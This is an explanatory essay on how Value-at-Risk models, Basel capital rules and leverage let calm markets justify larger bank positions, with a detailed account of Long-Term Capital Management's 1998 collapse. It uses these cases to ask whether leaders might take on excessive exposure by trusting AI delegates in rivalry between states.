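# Trusted risk models and leverage in finance as a precedent for AI delegates in state rivalry

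## Leverage, rare losses and the comparison with AI delegates

Banks and investment funds pay for most of what they own with borrowed money. In the 1990s and 2000s, many of them used quantitative models to decide how much risk they could carry, and the largest losses, in 1998 and in 2007 and 2008, came in the conditions that the models described worst. Three cases make up most of the history. Large banks limited their traders' risk using value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability, such as 1%, over a stated period. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, came within days of default in September 1998, according to the official US account, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). Before 2008, banks and rating agencies used the Gaussian copula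 to assess securities made from pooled loans. This formula combines the default probabilities of separate borrowers into one joint distribution.

Political leaders may face a similar choice. A leader whose AI system has a good record of interpreting a rival state's behavior, or of bargaining with one, might accept larger stakes in a confrontation than they would on human advice. Whether finance is a precedent for this depends on how trusted risk models affected risk-taking there.

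### Balance sheets and leverage

A balance sheet lists a firm's assets, such as loans, bonds, shares and buildings, and the claims of the people who paid for them: debt for lenders and equity for owners. A firm with $100 of assets might have $96 from lenders and $4 from owners. If the assets fall by 4%, to $96, the firm still owes $96, so the owners lose their entire $4. The lenders bear any further loss.

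Leverage is total assets divided by equity, so this firm has leverage of 25 to 1. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, had about the same leverage in November 2005, when its equity was around 4% of its total assets (Adrian and Shin 2008, *Liquidity and Leverage*). Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* quotes the official US inquiry into the crisis, which found that by 2007 the five major investment banks had leverage as high as 40 to 1 by one measure. At that ratio, a 2.5% fall in the value of assets wipes out the owners' equity.

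Borrowing is attractive because it magnifies gains in the same proportion as losses. Feldman (2000), reviewing the book *When Genius Failed*, gives the example of a sister and brother who each buy a $150,000 house. The sister pays cash, while the brother puts down $10,000 and borrows the rest. Both houses then gain $5,000 in value, so she earns 3.3% on her money and he earns 50%. Had the houses lost $10,000 instead, she would have lost about 7% and he would have lost everything he put in.

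Leverage can also change without anyone deciding to change it. It rises when assets lose value, so a firm is most fragile just after it has lost money. Leverage is A / (A − D), where A is assets and D is debt. With debt fixed at $96, a 1% fall in assets raises the small firm's leverage from 25 to 33, a 2% fall raises it to 49, and a 3% fall raises it to 97.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets also defines leverage a second way, as economic risk relative to capital. $100 of short-term government bills and $100 of shares in a young company give a firm the same ratio of assets to equity, but the shares are much riskier. Anyone can compute that ratio from a balance sheet, but to measure leverage by the second definition, a firm needs a model to estimate how much its assets might lose.

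### Collateral, haircuts and forced sales

Much of the borrowing in these cases took the form of short-term secured loans called repurchase agreements, or repos. The borrower hands over a security as collateral and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. In an example from Gorton and Metrick (2010), a bank sells a bond worth $100 for $80 and agrees to repurchase it for $88. The extra $8 is interest. The $20 gap between the bond's value and the cash advanced is the haircut, here 20%. It protects the lender if the bank fails to pay, because the lender keeps the bond, and its price can fall considerably before the lender loses money.

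Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* that the borrower has to cover the haircut out of its own capital, so the haircut limits leverage. A dollar of equity can support $5 of assets at a 20% haircut and $25 at 4%.

When prices fall, a leveraged investor may have to sell assets. *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* (Brunnermeier 2009) gives the example of an investor that buys $100 million of assets with $10 million of its own money. If the assets fall to $95 million, the investor's capital halves to $5 million. To keep leverage at 10, the investor must cut its holdings to $50 million, which means selling $45 million of assets while the price is low. The effect is stronger at 25 to 1. A 1% fall leaves the small firm with $3 of equity and $99 of assets. With a 4% haircut, $3 supports only $75 of assets, so the firm has to sell $24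 of assets after losing $1.

Those sales push the price down further, which causes new losses and new sales. The natural buyers may be short of capital for the same reason, or may prefer to wait for the bottom. Lenders then tend to make things worse by raising the haircut. If it goes from 4% to 5%, the same $3 supports only $60, and the firm must sell $39 instead of $24. An asset whose price has fallen only because somebody had to sell is a bargain and ought to make good collateral. In the model of Brunnermeier and Pedersen, lenders who know that the fall is temporary can lower their haircuts. But lenders who cannot tell a forced sale from bad news about the asset see volatile prices, expect more volatility, and raise haircuts to protect themselves. In October 1987 the margin on one futures contract, which works like a haircut, rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

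A leveraged firm can therefore fail because of a temporary loss, even if prices would have recovered a month later.

### Tail risk and correlation

Tail risk is the risk of rare, very large losses. For example, a trade might earn $1 in 99 months out of 100 and lose $150 in the remaining month. It loses an average of 51 cents a month, but in any of the 99 good months it looks the same as a trade that earns $1 every month. Selling insurance too cheaply carries this kind of risk, and so does lending to people who will default only in a deep recession.

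Correlation measures how strongly two assets or borrowers tend to do badly at the same time, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they move together. Suppose two borrowers each have a 5% chance of default this year. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance that both happen is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If whatever ruins one borrower always ruins the other, the chance is 5%, twenty times as high, even though neither borrower is individually riskier. For a lender who loses money only when both default, the risk therefore depends mainly on the correlation.

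Correlation is hard to estimate because quiet years provide few examples of joint disasters, and because it can change when it matters most. If the same leveraged firms own two unrelated kinds of bond and have to sell both, for example, the prices of both will drop together. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets warned in 1999 that models based only on very recent prices could understate both the size of future shocks and their correlation.

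### How a number becomes permission

Inside a bank, a risk model combines a list of positions with data about how such positions have behaved and returns a number that estimates their risk. Once managers have set a limit, a number below it allows the trader to carry on or buy more. Reports to the board use the same number, which can also determine how much capital regulators require. The model does not make these decisions. As the President's Working Group on Financial Markets observed, how much estimated risk a firm can safely bear per dollar of capital depends in the end on its managers' judgement.

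The Swiss bank UBS is an extreme example of this. Its investment bank put together collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and sell claims on them in slices, or tranches. The safest slice, called super senior, had the top credit rating of AAA and paid very little interest, so few outsiders bought it and UBS kept many of these slices itself. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's investigation, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), describes what followed. UBS treated the slices as neutral for value-at-risk, so they did not appear in key internal risk reports. They required little regulatory capital, and most business lines had no limit on the face value they could hold. Because each dollar earned so little, the business was worthwhile only in bulk, and the holding reached $50 billion before the crisis. UBS wrote off about $21.7 billion on it.

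UBS had approval procedures, but it applied them rather late and to one transaction at a time, and many individually harmless approvals can add up to a very large bet. A crude limit on total assets, regardless of how safe each asset was, would have caught the growth. The bank discussed such limits from 2005 and introduced them in mid-2007.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the US inquiry that Slate quotes, wrote that "too often, risk management became risk justification." It also blamed the crisis on human action and inaction, and expressly declined to blame "computer models gone haywire". These statements can both be true, but they leave open whether firms took the risk because they believed their models' risk estimates, or wanted the risk anyway and found the estimates convenient.

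### Four claims

Applying the argument about banks to states requires three more terms. A principal is the person or state that a delegate acts for and that bears the consequences. An AI delegate is an AI system that assesses, recommends, negotiates or acts for a principal within a mandate. Exposure is how much the principal stands to lose if the model or delegate fails, and leverage is its financial form. A government might, for example, move warships closer to a rival's coast because its AI system has judged that rival correctly for years. Its exposure is what it would lose if the system misjudged the rival.

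The comparison between trusted risk models and trusted AI delegates then comes to four claims:

1. The model was reliable in ordinary conditions.
2. People used that reliability to justify larger exposure.
3. The added exposure lay where the model was weakest.
4. AI delegates would have the same effect on leaders in rivalry between states.

Reliability in ordinary conditions is the easiest of these to check, because a bank can compare its forecasts with its results each day. If the models did poorly even in calm years, the crises are examples of bad models failing, and we can learn little from them about good models.

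Whether reliability justified the exposure is a causal question, and a much harder one, because answering it requires some idea of what the same firm would have done with a worse model or none. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) describes one possible route from risk measurement to exposure. If lenders hold a bank's probability of failure fixed, its balance sheet can expand whenever measured risk falls, even if nobody becomes more willing to take risks. But there are always other possible causes. UBS had set its investment bank ambitious targets for catching up with competitors, and it funded all its businesses on the same generous terms. The funding terms are themselves hard to separate from trust in risk controls, since the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the uniform terms were possible because people at UBS generally believed its controls were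 sensitive enough.

A simple mechanism would explain why exposure gathered where the model was weakest. Suppose two trades earn the same return and are equally risky, but the model measures one of them at half its true risk. A trader working under a risk limit can hold twice as much of that one, so money can flow towards the error without anyone knowing about it. The alternative is that firms expanded all their positions in proportion. If the mechanism was at work, the positions that grew fastest should also be the ones the model measured worst. UBS fits this pattern well, but it is only one bank, and it was investigated because it lost far more than most of its competitors.

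The financial record doesn't directly test the claim about states. A state has no equity in dollars and no lender who revalues its position every evening and asks for cash. It therefore faces no forced sale, but it also faces no haircut, so no outsider with money at stake limits how much a government risks on its delegate's judgement. A rival state, unlike a bond, can study the delegate and look for situations in which it fails. A delegate could also reduce risk-taking, since one that assesses the rival accurately may advise a leader to back off.

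## How value-at-risk limits let calm markets justify larger positions

A value-at-risk (VaR) limit lets a bank hold larger positions when markets are calm. The bank estimates from recent prices how much a position could lose. When that estimate falls, the bank can hold more of the position without raising the limit.

The formal definition, as Adrian and Shin give it, starts from a bank with assets worth A₀ today and an uncertain amount A at the end of the period. At confidence level c, VaR is the smallest non-negative number V for which

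Prob(A < A₀ − V) ≤ 1 − c

With c at 99%, the bank loses more than V in at most one period out of 100. The definition limits how often losses exceed V but not how large those losses can be.

To get a number out of this, the bank needs a probability distribution for its returns, and the normal distribution gives the simplest answer. Suppose the return on a position worth A has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The loss exceeds V when the return is below −V/A. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time, so the 99% VaR is the V at which −V/A = μ − 2.33σ. Rearranged, that is

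V = A(2.33σ − μ)

Over a single day the mean return is tiny next to the volatility σ, so dropping it changes little and leaves V = 2.33σA. For a ten-day VaR, σ is multiplied by the square root of ten, about 3.16, if daily returns are independent. Apart from the size of the position, only σ is left to estimate.

### From past prices to a permitted position

In October 1994 the American bank J.P. Morgan published its internal method for measuring risk, RiskMetrics, in a fifty-page document, along with free data on volatility and correlation in about twenty markets. The industry had few standards at the time, and RiskMetrics became the benchmark, according to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*.

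Suppose a desk trades a share index under a one-day 99% VaR limit of $10 million. The risk department takes the past year's daily returns and finds a standard deviation of 1%. Each dollar in the index then has a VaR of 2.33 cents, so the desk can hold about $430 million. If the standard deviation drops to 0.6%, VaR per dollar drops to 1.4 cents and the same limit allows about $715 million. If the standard deviation rises to 2%, the limit allows only about $215 million.

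The limit can also loosen without any change in the market. Suppose the past 250 trading days include one bad month in which the bank lost money. Volatility was 3% on those 21 days and 0.8% on the other 229. The standard deviation for the whole year is about 1.16%, and the desk can hold about $370 million. Once the bad month drops out of the one-year window, the estimate falls to 0.8% and the permitted position rises to about $540 million, even though the market is no safer than it was a month earlier.

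A desk usually has several such limits. The textbook chapter *Value-at-Risk* describes a soft limit, which indicates the target size of the portfolio, and a hard limit that positions must not exceed. According to the chapter, VaR originated as a way to apply consistent size limits to any type of investment. This is an advantage over a limit on face value, which ignores how risky each asset is. Volatility also comes in clusters, so one quiet month usually follows another. On most days, a desk that expands after a calm spell is responding to correct information.

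### The 1996 Basel amendment

Regulators soon tied capital to the same number. The Basle Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the large industrial countries, had proposed a standard formula for trading risk in 1993. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Committee agreed. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the terms, which national supervisors were to put into effect by the end of 1997. A bank had to compute VaR every day at 99% confidence, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, using at least one year of past data. Its capital charge was the higher of two amounts:

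- the previous day's VaR
- three times the average daily VaR over the previous 60 business days

The second amount normally applies, since yesterday's VaR is larger only if it is more than three times its recent average.

For the share index with a daily volatility of 1%, ten-day VaR is about 7.4% of the position, so the capital charge is about 22%, and a bank can hold roughly $4.50 of the index per dollar of capital. For a bond with a daily volatility of 0.1%, the charge is 2.2%, and the bank can hold about $45 per dollar of capital. Both calculations leave out a separate charge for risks specific to one issuer. The rule therefore allowed more leverage on assets whose prices had been less volatile.

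Many banks thought that a multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier at all. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision disagreed. In the document that gave VaR its official role, it explained why it didn't believe the number was accurate. Extreme price moves are more common than the normal distribution implies, and volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. The models also left out trading within the day and exceptional events, and they simplified the pricing of complex instruments such as options.

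But their remedy, a multiplier of three, was proportional to measured VaR. Under the normal distribution, it is just enough if true volatility is three times the estimate. The multiplier raises the capital required at every level of measured risk, but if measured VaR halves, required capital still halves once the 60-day average fully reflects the fall. The Committee warned that a short window of data could produce a very low measure of risk if it coincided with an unusually long stable period, and this was one reason it required at least a year of data. That minimum gives little protection against a calm that lasts four years.

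The final version also relaxed the treatment of correlation. Under the 1995 proposal, a bank had to add up its VaR for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, as if it would suffer losses in all four at the same time. The 1996 version let the bank use the correlations in its own data if its supervisor approved of the method. Two categories with a VaR of $10 million each add up to $20 million under the 1995 rule. If they are uncorrelated in the bank's data, their combined VaR under the 1996 rule is $14.1 million, a 29% reduction with no change in what the bank owns. The Committee wanted to reward diversification, and it required stress tests of whether the correlations were stable.

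Supervisors could raise the multiplier for a bank whose losses exceeded its VaR too often, and they still do. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that the Federal Reserve raised JP Morgan's multiplier to 3.5 after a third successive cluster of breaches. But the penalty comes after the losses, and a bank has few breaches during a long calm.

### Leverage as the inverse of measured risk

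The same logic applies to a bank's whole balance sheet. Suppose a bank keeps just enough equity to cover its VaR, so that E = V. Adrian and Shin call this the VaR rule. Unit VaR, written v, is VaR per dollar of assets, so V = vA. Substituting gives E = vA, and leverage is

A / E = 1 / v

If unit VaR is 4%, the rule permits a bank with $1 billion of equity to hold $25 billion of assets. If a calm period brings unit VaR down to 2.5%, the limit rises to $40 billion, and the bank can borrow another $15 billion without raising new equity. The model's estimate of the chance that the bank loses all its equity is still 1%. But a 4% fall in assets, which would have just used up the equity before the bank expanded, now costs $1.6 billion and leaves the lenders $600 million short.

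Then unit VaR jumps to 8%. Even if the bank has lost nothing yet, the rule now permits only $12.5 billion of assets, so it has to sell $27.5 billion, more than two-thirds of what it owns. If the same shock also takes 1% off its $40 billion of assets, equity falls to $600 million, the rule permits only $7.5 billion, and the bank has to sell $32.1 billion. Jorion (2007), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, describes the worry that VaR limits would make many banks sell at once, starting the spiral of forced sales and falling prices described earlier.

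A bank may behave like this because its managers trust the risk number or because, as mentioned earlier, its lenders impose the rule. Adrian and Shin derive the rule from a conflict between lenders and owners. In their model, a bank can buy good securities or substandard ones, which pay less on average but have a wider spread of outcomes. The owners keep the gains if a gamble on substandard securities succeeds, but the lenders bear any losses beyond the owners' equity, so the gamble becomes more tempting as debt grows. Lenders therefore cap the debt at the point where the bank still prefers the good securities.

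The main result is that the probability of default at this cap is the same in a boom as in a slump, provided that payoffs follow one of the distributions that statisticians use for extreme outcomes. In one special case the probability has an explicit formula:

α = (r_H − r_L) / (s(e^(k/s) − 1))

Here r_H and r_L are the expected returns on the good and the substandard securities, s is the spread of outcomes, and k is how far the outcomes of the substandard security lie below those of the good one. The state of the economy, which moves all payoffs up or down together, no longer appears in the formula. So when times are good, lenders allow more debt, until default is as likely as before.

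The formula still contains s. But the proof covers a shift in the average outcome, and a calm market is mostly one in which the spread has narrowed, so the model fits calm markets less closely than the name "VaR rule" suggests. It does show that leverage can rise in good times even when everybody understands the risks correctly. So a bank borrowing more as its VaR falls isn't, by itself, evidence that anyone trusted a model too much.

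### What eight American banks did

Adrian and Shin compared the rule with the published accounts of eight large US banks. Five were investment banks: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Bear Stearns. The other three were JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Bank of America, the commercial banks with the largest trading operations.

From 2001 to early 2007, unit VaR at these banks stayed within a narrow band. In the crisis it rose by more than five of its pre-crisis standard deviations. Average leverage fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, and the ratio of VaR to equity barely moved. This is what the rule predicts: risk per dollar went up, the number of dollars went down, and measured risk relative to equity stayed about where it was. (The comparison tests whether the ratio was constant. It doesn't show that equity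 equaled VaR in dollars, and a bank that always kept ten times its VaR would pass too.)

The banks adjusted their size almost entirely by borrowing or repaying debt. Across all US broker-dealers from 1990 to 2012, a $1 change in assets over a quarter came with a change of almost exactly $1 in debt and almost no change in equity.

Leverage responded less to measured risk than this rule predicts. If leverage is 1/v, a 1% fall in unit VaR should raise leverage by about 1%, giving a coefficient of −1 when both are in logarithms. Adrian and Shin estimated coefficients between −0.38 and −0.48 for the five investment banks. At that rate, a fall in unit VaR from 4% to 2.5% would raise leverage from 25 to about 30 or 31, rather than 40. Annual changes in leverage and unit VaR followed a slope close to −1 only during the crisis, from the third quarter of 2007 to the end of 2009.

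Another problem is that both variables contain the bank's assets. If a bank's assets shrink for any reason while its VaR and equity stay the same, leverage falls and unit VaR rises in exact proportion, so the slope is −1 even if the bank follows no rule. Measures of risk that don't have assets in the denominator avoid this. Quarterly growth in leverage had a correlation of −0.52 with changes in the price of insurance against the banks' default, and −0.31 with earlier changes in the volatility implied by options on their shares. The pattern is therefore more than a result of assets appearing in both variables. But these measures are market prices, which could have affected leverage by worrying lenders as easily as through the banks' own limits.

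The timing also supports this. Unit VaR peaked in June 2009, about six months after the options market's measure, because VaR is calculated from a window of past data. By then the steepest fall in leverage was over, and some banks had left the sample: Bear Stearns and Lehman had failed, and Merrill Lynch had merged with Bank of America. Lenders and frightened managers probably caused a good part of the fall in leverage that the VaR rule describes.

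The years before the crisis matter more for whether calm justifies larger positions, but they provide little evidence. Average leverage at the eight banks increased only slightly up to March 2008. Adrian and Shin's data are therefore much stronger evidence that rising measured risk goes with forced shrinking than that falling measured risk leads to expansion. The data don't refute the second idea, because unit VaR was roughly flat from 2001 to 2007 and the rule had little to respond to.

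Even the slight increase may not reflect confidence. In *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, Samiri (2024) models a bank under a VaR constraint and shows that its leverage can rise after a bad shock, if the shock destroys a lot of equity without making future defaults look much more likely. In US data, the financial sector's equity dropped sharply at the start of the crisis while its leverage peaked, partly because companies drew on credit lines that banks had already promised and securitized assets returned to the banks' balance sheets. From 1981 to 2022, however, Samiri finds that leverage tended to be higher when the economy was strong, with a correlation between leverage and GDP of 0.49 in annual data and 0.24 in quarterly data.

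All of these results use book equity, the accounting difference between assets and debt. When Adrian and Shin used the banks' stock-market value instead, the pattern reversed and leverage was highest in bad times, because share prices had collapsed. They prefer book values because they want to explain how much banks lend. Book values are also better for studying the risk that managers chose to take, since managers choose the size of the balance sheet but not the share price.

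### Long calms and later crises

A longer record gives more support to the idea that calm leads to expansion. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, used stock-market returns for 60 countries, going back as far as 1800, and the dates of 259 banking crises to test whether a crisis was more likely after volatility had been above or below its trend. They calculated volatility for each country and year from twelve monthly returns and estimated the trend using only data available at the time.

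Unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not once factors like inflation and public debt were controlled for. Averaged over the previous five years, a 1% fall in volatility below its trend went with a 1.01% increase in the probability of a crisis. The effect was weaker for a single year of calm (0.64%) and for ten years (0.84%). The proposed explanation is that a few quiet years are needed to change people's expectations and let imbalances build up, while after a very long calm people stop seeing it as unusual. Given one crisis year and one other year, ranking the two by low volatility alone identified the crisis year as riskier 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

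They also looked at the steps in between. After long periods of low volatility, credit rose above trend in data covering 37 countries since the 1960s, and the leverage of financial institutions did the same in data covering 31 countries since the 1980s. Leverage still rose when they controlled for the amount of credit in the economy. The eight American banks hardly show this expansion in calm periods, but it appears here in a much larger sample and over several years instead of a quarter.

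This is weak evidence about risk models, however. For most of those two centuries no bank had a VaR limit, and people can become optimistic in quiet times without a formula. Danielsson and colleagues found no significant relationship before the First World War and strong support for one between 1985 and 2006, when banks adopted VaR. But by then stock markets also mattered far more to the economy, and banks had changed from partnerships into limited companies whose owners could lose no more than they had put in. Any of these three changes could explain the difference, so comparing the periods does not isolate the effect of VaR.

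The result depends on the sample, too. The relationship disappeared with another list of crises, covering 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006. It also disappeared when the original list was restricted to the same countries and years, so the cause was probably the smaller sample and not the choice of crisis dates. Banking crises are rare, and forty years of data from two dozen countries may contain too few to reveal the relationship.

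The tendency to take more risk in quiet times seems to be older than VaR, and VaR limits seem to have made it systematic. A manager who feels uneasy about a long calm can hold back, but a fixed VaR limit lets the position grow as estimated risk falls, unless somebody intervenes.

### How a limit moves risk into the tail

A VaR limit affects what a bank holds as well as how much, because VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold. Suppose a position loses $100 million with a probability of 0.5% and otherwise earns a small profit. The chance of any loss is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is zero, even though the possible loss has an expected value of $500,000. A desk could therefore hold the position under any VaR limit.

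With two independent positions of this kind, the chance that at least one fails is 0.9975%, and VaR is still zero. With three, the chance is 1.49% and VaR jumps to $100 million, even if each position belongs to a separate desk that reports a VaR of zero. If the bank instead buys ten positions that all fail in the same event, the chance of a loss is still 0.5%, so VaR is zero again. VaR is therefore lower for this concentrated bet than for the three independent positions, even though the bank would lose $1 billion if the event occurred.

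Ordinary loans can produce the same effect. *VAR versus expected shortfall* gives the example of two $10 million loans, each with a 1.25% chance of default. If a loan defaults, the amount recovered is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the full $10 million. Ignoring interest, each loan has a 99% VaR of $2 million. If the defaults are independent, the two loans together have a VaR of about $6 million, but a bank that held them on separate desks and added the desks' VaRs would count only $4 million.

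The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision knew about part of this gap. Banks had given it little evidence that their models captured the risks of individual debt securities, and the models generally left out event and default risk. It therefore set a minimum charge for these risks, equal to half the charge under the standard formula, even for banks that did model them.

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) shows that a VaR limit can increase the worst losses even if the risk model is perfect. The paper's investor knows the true probabilities, can buy insurance against any outcome, and wants the best result given an ordinary dislike of risk. The limit requires only that the chance of ending below some floor not exceed a set probability, such as 1%. The investor complies as cheaply as possible by insuring against moderately bad outcomes up to the floor and leaving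 the worst 1% uninsured, because insurance against the worst outcomes costs the most.

A small example shows how meeting a value-at-risk limit can leave an investor with less money in the worst outcome, when it is most needed. An investor with $100 faces a good outcome with a probability of 60%, a middling one with 39% and a terrible one with 1%. A claim that pays $1 in the good outcome costs 54 cents, and equivalent claims for the middling and terrible outcomes cost 44 cents and 2 cents. If the investor divides the $100 among these claims in proportion to the probabilities, which is optimal for one common description of risk aversion, the results are about $111, $89 and $50. If the chance of ending below $95 must not exceed 1%, the investor has to raise the middling result to $95 by accepting less in the other two outcomes. The results are then about $106, $95 and $48.

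Basak and Shapiro prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, the expected size of extreme losses is at least as high with a value-at-risk limit as without one. When markets have fallen far enough that the floor may not hold, an investor with the limit buys more shares than one without it, in the hope of getting back above the floor. They compare this with a limit on the expected size of losses, under which the investor partly insures against the worst outcomes too and loses less in them than an investor with no limit.

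These results come from mathematical models, not from observing banks. The investor has to meet the limit only on one fixed date, whereas a trading desk has to meet it every day. The investor can also insure against every outcome, which isn't possible in real markets. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) later allowed for sudden jumps in prices and found that the investor then moved closer to full insurance, which made the problem less severe. Basak and Shapiro find that investors with VaR limits make the whole market more volatile when prices are falling. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, using a related model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that these investors tend to reduce volatility, as regulators intended, though with undesirable side effects in some cases.

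## Long-Term Capital Management: a cautious model and widely copied trades

Nobody imposed a value-at-risk limit on the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), because hedge funds had no capital requirements and only their lenders could restrict how much they borrowed. LTCM calculated its value-at-risk anyway, and deliberately made the estimate more pessimistic than its data suggested. It still lost almost 90% of its capital between January and September 1998, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

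The fund had begun trading in February 1994. Its founder, John Meriwether, had led a celebrated bond-trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, and its partners included Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, who had helped create the standard theory of option prices. In *Arbitrage*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006) reconstructed the fund's trades and risk model, largely from interviews with the partners and their competitors.

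### How a convergence trade works

A convergence trade is a bet that the prices of two similar assets will move closer together. Many of LTCM's trades involved interest-rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed interest rate on a notional sum and the other pays a floating rate that follows short-term rates. The swap spread is the gap between the fixed rate on a swap and the yield on a government bond of similar maturity.

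Suppose a ten-year government bond yields 6% and the fixed rate on a ten-year swap is 6.4%. A trader who thinks that this gap is too wide takes three steps:

1. Borrow the government bond and sell it, paying the bond's 6% to its owner until the trader buys it back.
2. Enter a swap to receive 6.4% fixed and pay the floating rate.
3. Lend out the cash from the bond sale at a short-term rate, which roughly covers the floating payments.

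This leaves the trader with about 0.4% a year before costs, plus a gain if the gap narrows. If all interest rates rise by one point, the swap loses value, but the bond becomes cheaper to buy back by about the same amount, so the general direction of interest rates barely affects the trader's profit. If the gap widens, the trader has a loss on paper but can wait, in principle until both contracts mature.

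The profit is small relative to the position. In one swap-spread trade that MacKenzie describes, this time a bet on a wider gap, LTCM earned $35 million, or 0.7%, on a $5 billion position in eight months or less. But the fund committed only $100–125 million of its own capital, with about $50 million covering the haircut and the rest held in reserve against adverse price moves. Leverage was therefore between 40 and 50 to 1, and the fund's return on its own capital was 28% to 35%.

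Some of LTCM's trades had no maturity date. Royal Dutch and Shell were separately listed companies that split the income of one oil group in a fixed 60:40 ratio, yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell shares and sold Royal Dutch shares short. The dividends did not cover the cost of financing the position, so the trade would make money only if the premium shrank. LTCM expected a change in British tax law to shrink it.

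### Returns, leverage and the capital LTCM gave back

In August 1997 LTCM had $126 billion of assets and $6.7 billion of capital, a leverage ratio of about 19 to 1. Between June 1994 and December 1997 the ratio ranged from 14 to 31. Most hedge funds stayed below 2 to 1, but LTCM's ratio was normal for an investment bank. GAO lists 1998 ratios from 22 at Morgan Stanley to 34 at Goldman Sachs. However, the banks' assets were less volatile, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets thought that LTCM's exposure to certain market risks was probably several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio. LTCM was therefore more leveraged than the banks by the second definition, risk relative to capital.

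After fees, investors earned 42.8% in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996, but slightly less than 20% in 1997. Eric Rosenfeld, one of the partners, told MacKenzie that good opportunities had become much scarcer. At the end of 1997 the fund returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital by 36%, to $4.8 billion. The fund apparently kept its positions as large as before. Its leverage was then 28 to 1, and would have been about 18 to 1 with the old capital.

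LTCM's decision to hold the same positions with 36% less capital was the closest it came to using a good record to justify more exposure. The fund had told investors to expect its value to fluctuate by 20% a year, measured as a standard deviation, and the actual figure had been 11%. Cutting capital by 36% multiplies that figure by 1.56, which gives about 17%. Judging by its record, LTCM could raise its leverage by more than half and still be less volatile than it had told investors to expect.

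There is no direct evidence that the partners reasoned this way. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets points to a simpler motive, since more leverage meant higher returns and fees per dollar of capital. But it also says the partners used their internal risk models to decide how much leverage was safe, so they may have already wanted more leverage and taken it on because the models indicated they could.

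### The margins in the risk model

LTCM's risk model used a volatility for each position and a correlation for each pair of positions, and the fund set both above their historical values. The standard deviation of the US swap spread had been about 12 basis points a year (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and LTCM assumed 15. Five years of data showed correlations of 0.1 or less between its positions, which made sense because nothing obvious connected, for example, Italian government bonds to the price of Shell shares. LTCM assumed correlations of around 0.3.

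With these margins, the model predicted a volatility of 14.5% a year, while the actual figure was 11%. So in ordinary conditions the model was reliable, and where it erred, it overestimated risk.

The partners also tested the portfolio against events too extreme for the model, including a stock-market crash, an Italian default and the failure of European monetary union. They set money aside in case lenders suddenly raised haircuts, bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default, and required investors to leave their money in the fund for at least three years. According to the newsletter Capital Gains, the partner Victor Haghani later wrote that the fund had told investors in October 1994 to expect larger maximum losses than its models predicted.

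The President's Working Group on Financial Markets didn't know in 1999 how large a margin of error the partners had allowed. The figures come from interviews the partners gave after the collapse, when they had a reason to present themselves as careful. But investors could see at the time that the returns were steady, and MacKenzie found hardly anyone, inside or outside the fund, who could be shown to have called it reckless before the crisis.

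### August and September 1998

On July 7, 1998, Salomon Brothers announced it was closing its US arbitrage desk, which held many of the same trades as LTCM. The staff who sold off the desk's portfolio were not accountable for the losses, so they sold quickly, and prices moved against everyone else who held those trades. On August 17, Russia defaulted on its ruble debt and devalued its currency. LTCM had little money in Russia, but investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, and traders who had lost money in Russia sold unrelated holdings to raise cash. Many of the gaps that LTCM expected to narrow widened instead.

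On August 21, swap spreads jumped in the United States and Britain, and two companies called off a merger that LTCM had bet on. The fund lost $550 million in one day. That was about 13% of its capital at the end of July, whereas the model's daily standard deviation was less than 1%. Correlations between its positions rose to around 0.7. Over August, its capital fell 44%, from $4.1 billion to $2.3 billion. It still had more than $125 billion of assets, so its leverage was above 50 to 1.

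LTCM still had more cash and credit than it needed to finance its positions. On September 2, Meriwether faxed investors an estimate of the loss and invited them to put in more money, since wider gaps made the trades more attractive. The letter was on the internet within minutes. Traders now expected LTCM to be forced to sell, so they avoided whatever they thought it owned. Hurricane bonds, which insurers use to pass on storm risk, fell 20% that day, although hurricanes had not become more likely.

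The fund's banks added to its losses. LTCM and each bank exchanged collateral as the value of their contracts changed, but with so little trading, a bank could defend a wide range of prices. A bank that feared LTCM would fail had good reason to choose the price least favorable to the fund, because it would then hold more of LTCM's collateral when the fund failed. On stock-index options alone, this cost the fund about $1 billion, nearly half of its losses in September.

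By September 23, LTCM could have defaulted within hours. Fourteen banks and securities firms met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The previous owners kept a stake worth about $400 million.

The premium on Royal Dutch shares, which had been about 8%, rose above 17% at times during the crisis. It disappeared in the spring of 2001, so LTCM was right about the trade but couldn't hold it long enough.

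### How much the jump in correlation explains

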